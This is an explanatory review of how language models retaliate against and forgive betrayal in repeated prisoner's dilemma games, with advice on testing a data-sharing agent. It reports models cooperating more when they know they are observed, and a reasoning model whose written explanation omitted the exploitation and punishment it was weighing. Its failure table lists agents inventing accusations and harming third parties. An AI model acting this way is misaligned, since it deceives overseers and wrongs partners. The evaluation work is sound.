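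| Drop in cooperation | Share of times the model sends after both sent − share of times it sends after only it sent | 3/4 − 1/2 = 0.25 |

The model and its partner both sent their data in rounds 1 and 2. In round 3 the model sent again but the partner withheld, which was an unprovoked breach because the model had sent in the previous round. The model punished the partner by withholding in rounds 4 and 5, although the partner sent in both, and resumed sending in round 6. The partner withheld in round 6, but this doesn't count as a breach because it was only copying the model's move in round 5. The model kept sending, and both sent in rounds 7 and 8. The model then withheld in round 9, and the partner copied it in round 10, which doesn't count as a breach either.

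It helps to run some familiar strategies against the same partner.

| Player | Retaliation | Forgiveness | Return time | Drop in cooperation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the transcript | 100% | 50% | 3 rounds | 0.25 | 27 |
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 100% | 1 round | 1 | 29 |
| Grim trigger | 100% | 0% | Never | 1 | 21 |
| Always sends | 0% | No punishment to end | 0 rounds | 0 | 27 |

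The model in the transcript earned as many points as a player that never punishes anyone, so you couldn't tell them apart by points alone. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both cooperate less after a betrayal, but they differ in whether they forgive the other player once it cooperates again.

Researchers also define the same terms differently. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) counts a defection as forgiven if the player cooperates in the next round. By that definition tit-for-tat never forgives, so a tester should check each paper's formula before comparing scores.

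### What the early tests found

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested GPT-4 and four other models in ten-round games. One partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. Changing the order of the options, their labels or the units of the payoffs made little difference.

In that experiment, the partner cooperated in the last nine rounds whatever GPT-4 did, so GPT-4 could earn 90 points in those rounds by defecting and 72 by cooperating. When the researchers told it that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected from the start. Its behavior looks more like exploitation than resentment, though many people took it as evidence that GPT-4 was unforgiving.

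In a 2023 preprint by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 started cooperating again from round 3 when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes. One sentence in the instructions was enough to change the response, which is useful for a designer whose partners have unreliable servers.

Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 games of the prisoner's dilemma, each 100 rounds long, against partners that cooperated at random at a fixed rate. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than people in published experiments, and forgave readily when the partner defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds unless its partner always cooperated. No model was nice, forgiving and retaliatory in the same setting, as tit-for-tat is. The partners didn't respond to the models' moves, so the lenient models gave up points without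 changing how their partners played.

Some newer open models are also lenient. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared models with people in established experiments. When partners changed between rounds, people cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several models cooperated more than 80% of the time. An agent that cooperates this readily with new partners would be an easy target for a cheat that moves from firm to firm.

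### Differences between developers' models

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, put models into seven tournaments with classic strategies such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The payoffs were the same as in the traffic example. They varied the chance that a game would end after each round and told the models what it was. The table shows how often two of the models cooperated.

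| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

When the game has a 75% chance of ending after each round, the discount factor is 0.25, too low for any threat to deter a breach. Gemini switched to defection and took over most of the population, while GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and died out. A designer who saw only the first row would think the two models behaved alike.

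Payne and Alloui-Cros also calculated how often each model cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. In a final tournament, Claude 3 Haiku was the most likely model to cooperate again after a partner had exploited it. The researchers ran each tournament only once and the models are now old, so these results are weak evidence of what the same companies' current models would do.

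Singh and colleagues tested how quickly models react when a partner's strategy changes. They matched models with 240 classic strategies, and in some games replaced the partner's strategy halfway through. When a cooperative partner began to defect constantly, the models' cooperation fell by about 20% and then slowly recovered, even though the partner kept defecting.

The best model took 3.7 rounds on average to adjust to a switch, and ten human players took 5.4. But the paper's introduction and list of contributions contradict these figures by describing the models as slower than people. The comparison is weak evidence because of this inconsistency and the small number of human players.

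### Reactions to exploiters

In May 2026, Jung and colleagues tested whether models withdraw cooperation from a partner that takes advantage of them. Five small open models played 30-round games, 50 against each of four partners. Two partners were generous and two were extortioners, which cooperate just often enough to make giving in worthwhile. The table shows each model's drop in cooperation after a partner exploited it, and how much more it cooperated with generous partners than with extortioners.

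| Model | Drop in cooperation | Extra cooperation with generous partners |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.93 | 53 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.47 | 33 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.14 | 7 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.09 | 2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.28 | −12 points |

Llama cooperated more after a partner exploited it than after a round of mutual cooperation. Qwen's reaction was closer to what a designer would want, but it also lost points. Against the harsher extortioner, a player that always cooperates averages about 1.9 points a round and the extortioner about 3.7, while both get 1 if neither cooperates. Refusing to be exploited makes sense if the exploiter might change its behaviour in response, but these partners followed fixed scripts.

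Qwen's written reasoning shows one cause of its defections. It often estimated the chance that its partner would cooperate, then worked out the best move for that round alone, without accounting for the effect on later rounds. After Jung and colleagues added a reminder that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total, Qwen's extra cooperation with generous partners rose from 53 to 80 points, while Llama barely changed. The prompt also stated the exact number of rounds, which was another reason to defect.

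### A model that mistook its partner

A model can also wrongly infer that a partner has betrayed it. Tirapongprasert and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B play 250 games of 30 rounds against five kinds of partner. They didn't tell the model how long a game would last and showed it only the last ten rounds. They interrupted its reasoning after each sentence to measure which kind of partner it had inferred and which move it was about to make.

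Reasoning helped the model against four of the five partners. Against a constant defector, for example, the average probability of the best move rose from 34% before the model reasoned to 94% afterwards. The exception was tit-for-tat, against which the best move is to cooperate. There, the probability fell from 71% to 35%.

Tit-for-tat never defects first, so the model must have started every one of these runs of mutual defection. After both sides had defected for a while, it increasingly concluded that its partner always defected. In 95% of the rounds where it ended with the wrong answer about a tit-for-tat partner, the right answer had appeared earlier in its reasoning. In one game, it considered early on that its partner might be playing tit-for-tat, then turned to the idea that the partner was trying to exploit it, and defected.

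The mistake was sometimes reasonable, because after ten rounds of mutual defection the two kinds of partner have identical records. But the model could have found out which kind it faced by cooperating once, at a loss of 1 point. Keeping a record of who broke the agreement first would also help.

The model's written reasoning left out some of what affected it. The researchers used a technique that estimates, from activity inside the model, which words it is close to producing. In 74% of rounds, the technique detected words related to exploitation that never appeared in the written text, and in 71% it did the same for words related to punishment. A tester should therefore judge an agent mainly by what it does, even when its explanation sounds calm.

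### Why the results transfer badly

A score from one test describes a model under one set of instructions. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao et al., 2026) measured how much the score changes when the instructions look different but the game stays the same. For each version of the instructions, two copies of a model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma 30 times. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation between two versions, in percentage points.

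| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the model's persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of the record of past rounds | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

The persona described a strategic player that wanted the highest payoff. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of rounds when it read this persona as a plain paragraph and in 23% when it read it as a descriptive list. Framing and record format mostly had smaller effects than layout, though framing mattered slightly more for DeepSeek. Chance could explain the framing effect for Gemini and the record-format effects for every model except GPT-5.2.

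These figures measure cooperation in general, not reactions to a breach. But a model that cooperates in only 23% of rounds can rarely be betrayed, so its retaliation and forgiveness scores would be based on very few cases.

Testing a model against fixed programs can hide how much its persona affects its cooperation. The change in GPT-5.2's persona shifted its cooperation by an average of 27 points against four simple programs, but by 75 points against a copy of itself. Claude and Gemini also shifted more against copies of themselves, since each copy reacts to the other's changed behaviour. DeepSeek shifted more against the programs.

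Other parts of the set-up matter too:

- Persona. Guo (2023), in *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, had pairs of GPT agents play five rounds. They cooperated nearly 100% of the time when both had instructions to care about fairness, less than 20% when one was selfish, and less than 10% when both were.
- Story. Lorè and Heydari (2024), in *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, describe a single-round game between friends in which GPT-4 cooperated because it would have no later chance to repair the friendship. Game theory treats the lack of a later round as a reason to defect.
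- Memory. In Fontana and colleagues' experiment, Llama 2 learned to defect against a constant defector within about ten rounds. If it saw the whole history, it drifted back to full cooperation after round 50, but if it saw only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting.
- Language. Huynh and colleagues ran the same ten-round game in English and Vietnamese with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, and found that the wording and language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model.

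Models may also recognise the test. Their training text includes decades of writing about the prisoner's dilemma, so a model can cooperate after a breach because it learned from that text that tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments. Singh and colleagues named the game in their prompt. Tirapongprasert and colleagues did not name the game or any strategy in theirs, but the model's output still mentioned tit-for-tat.

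A model that knows it is being watched may behave better than it would in actual use. In single-round games, Jung and colleagues told models either that future partners would see their choice or that the choice was anonymous. The reasoning models cooperated about 12 percentage points more when the choice was public. A tester can reduce this problem by using unfamiliar payoffs and presenting the exchange as part of an ordinary job.

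*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a stronger claim needs to survive more variations of the test. The claim that an agent is ready to handle a firm's contracts is a strong one, so the designer should test the exact model, instructions, memory and language that the agent will use, and then vary each of them.

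### A test closer to real work

In most of these experiments, the model could only cooperate or defect. A's agent can also ask B what happened, report the problem to a manager, or find another partner. A model that defected in these experiments might have asked a question instead if it had been able to.

A better test gives the model a job, such as planning tomorrow's delivery routes. The model has a mailbox, a shared folder, delivery logs, a route planner, a manager to write to and a directory of other firms. The tools should work, but only inside a sealed environment, so that a mistaken complaint can't reach a real company or the police. On the fourth morning, B's file is missing.

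The tester runs the same morning with four different causes:

- B's manager withheld the file to win a contract.
- B's server crashed.
- A's spam filter deleted the file.
- A dispatcher at A told B to stop.

Each version leaves evidence that the agent can find in the logs or by asking. If the agent punishes B equally often in all four, it is reacting to the missing file rather than to betrayal. The tester should record what the agent checked before acting, its responses in order, how long the exchange took to recover, and what each firm lost.

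The agent's partners should include models from several developers, some of them instructed to cheat. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85% of rounds when its opponents were mostly classic strategies, and in about 93% when it met more language models. A partner that writes messages can also argue, make excuses and apologise, which a fixed program can't do convincingly.

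Testers also need to run many games. With 30 games, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Rounds within one game influence each other, so 30 games of ten rounds don't count as 300 separate observations. Four causes, three wordings of the instructions, two languages and two partner models make 48 combinations. Ten games of each would give 480 games, or 120 for each cause, which would cut the margin for each cause to about 9 points.

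### Failures to look for

| Failure | Sign of it in the test | Situation that brings it out |
|---|---|---|
| Endless retaliation | The agent still withholds ten mornings after B has resumed and made up for the loss | One breach followed by steady deliveries |
| Endless tolerance | The agent keeps sending full data after five missing files, without asking or reporting | A constant defector, or a partner that apologises after each breach |
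| Harm to third parties | The agent cuts off accident warnings to vans that carry medicines, or punishes a firm for leaving a cartel | A partner with a hospital as a customer, or an unlawful agreement |
| Invented accusations | The agent states a breach or a motive that the evidence doesn't support | A file that A's own spam filter deleted |

To measure invented accusations, the tester can list every factual claim in the agent's messages about B and compare it with the logs. If the agent makes 40 such claims and six are unsupported, the rate of invented claims is 15%. "No file arrived by six" would count as supported if the folder was empty, but "you are holding back data to hurt us" would count as invented unless the agent had found evidence of that motive. If another language model does the comparison, a person should check a sample of the results.

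A small test can miss rare failures. If an agent makes no false accusations in 50 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 6%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 runs without a false accusation. Even at a 1% rate, an agent that handles a thousand missing files a year could make ten false accusations, so a person should approve serious accusations even after the agent passes the test.

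Correcting one failure can cause another. Telling the agent that partners make mistakes may end its feuds, as it did for GPT-4, but could also make the agent tolerate a cheat for longer. The designer should therefore rerun every scenario after changing the instructions, and again whenever the developer updates the model.
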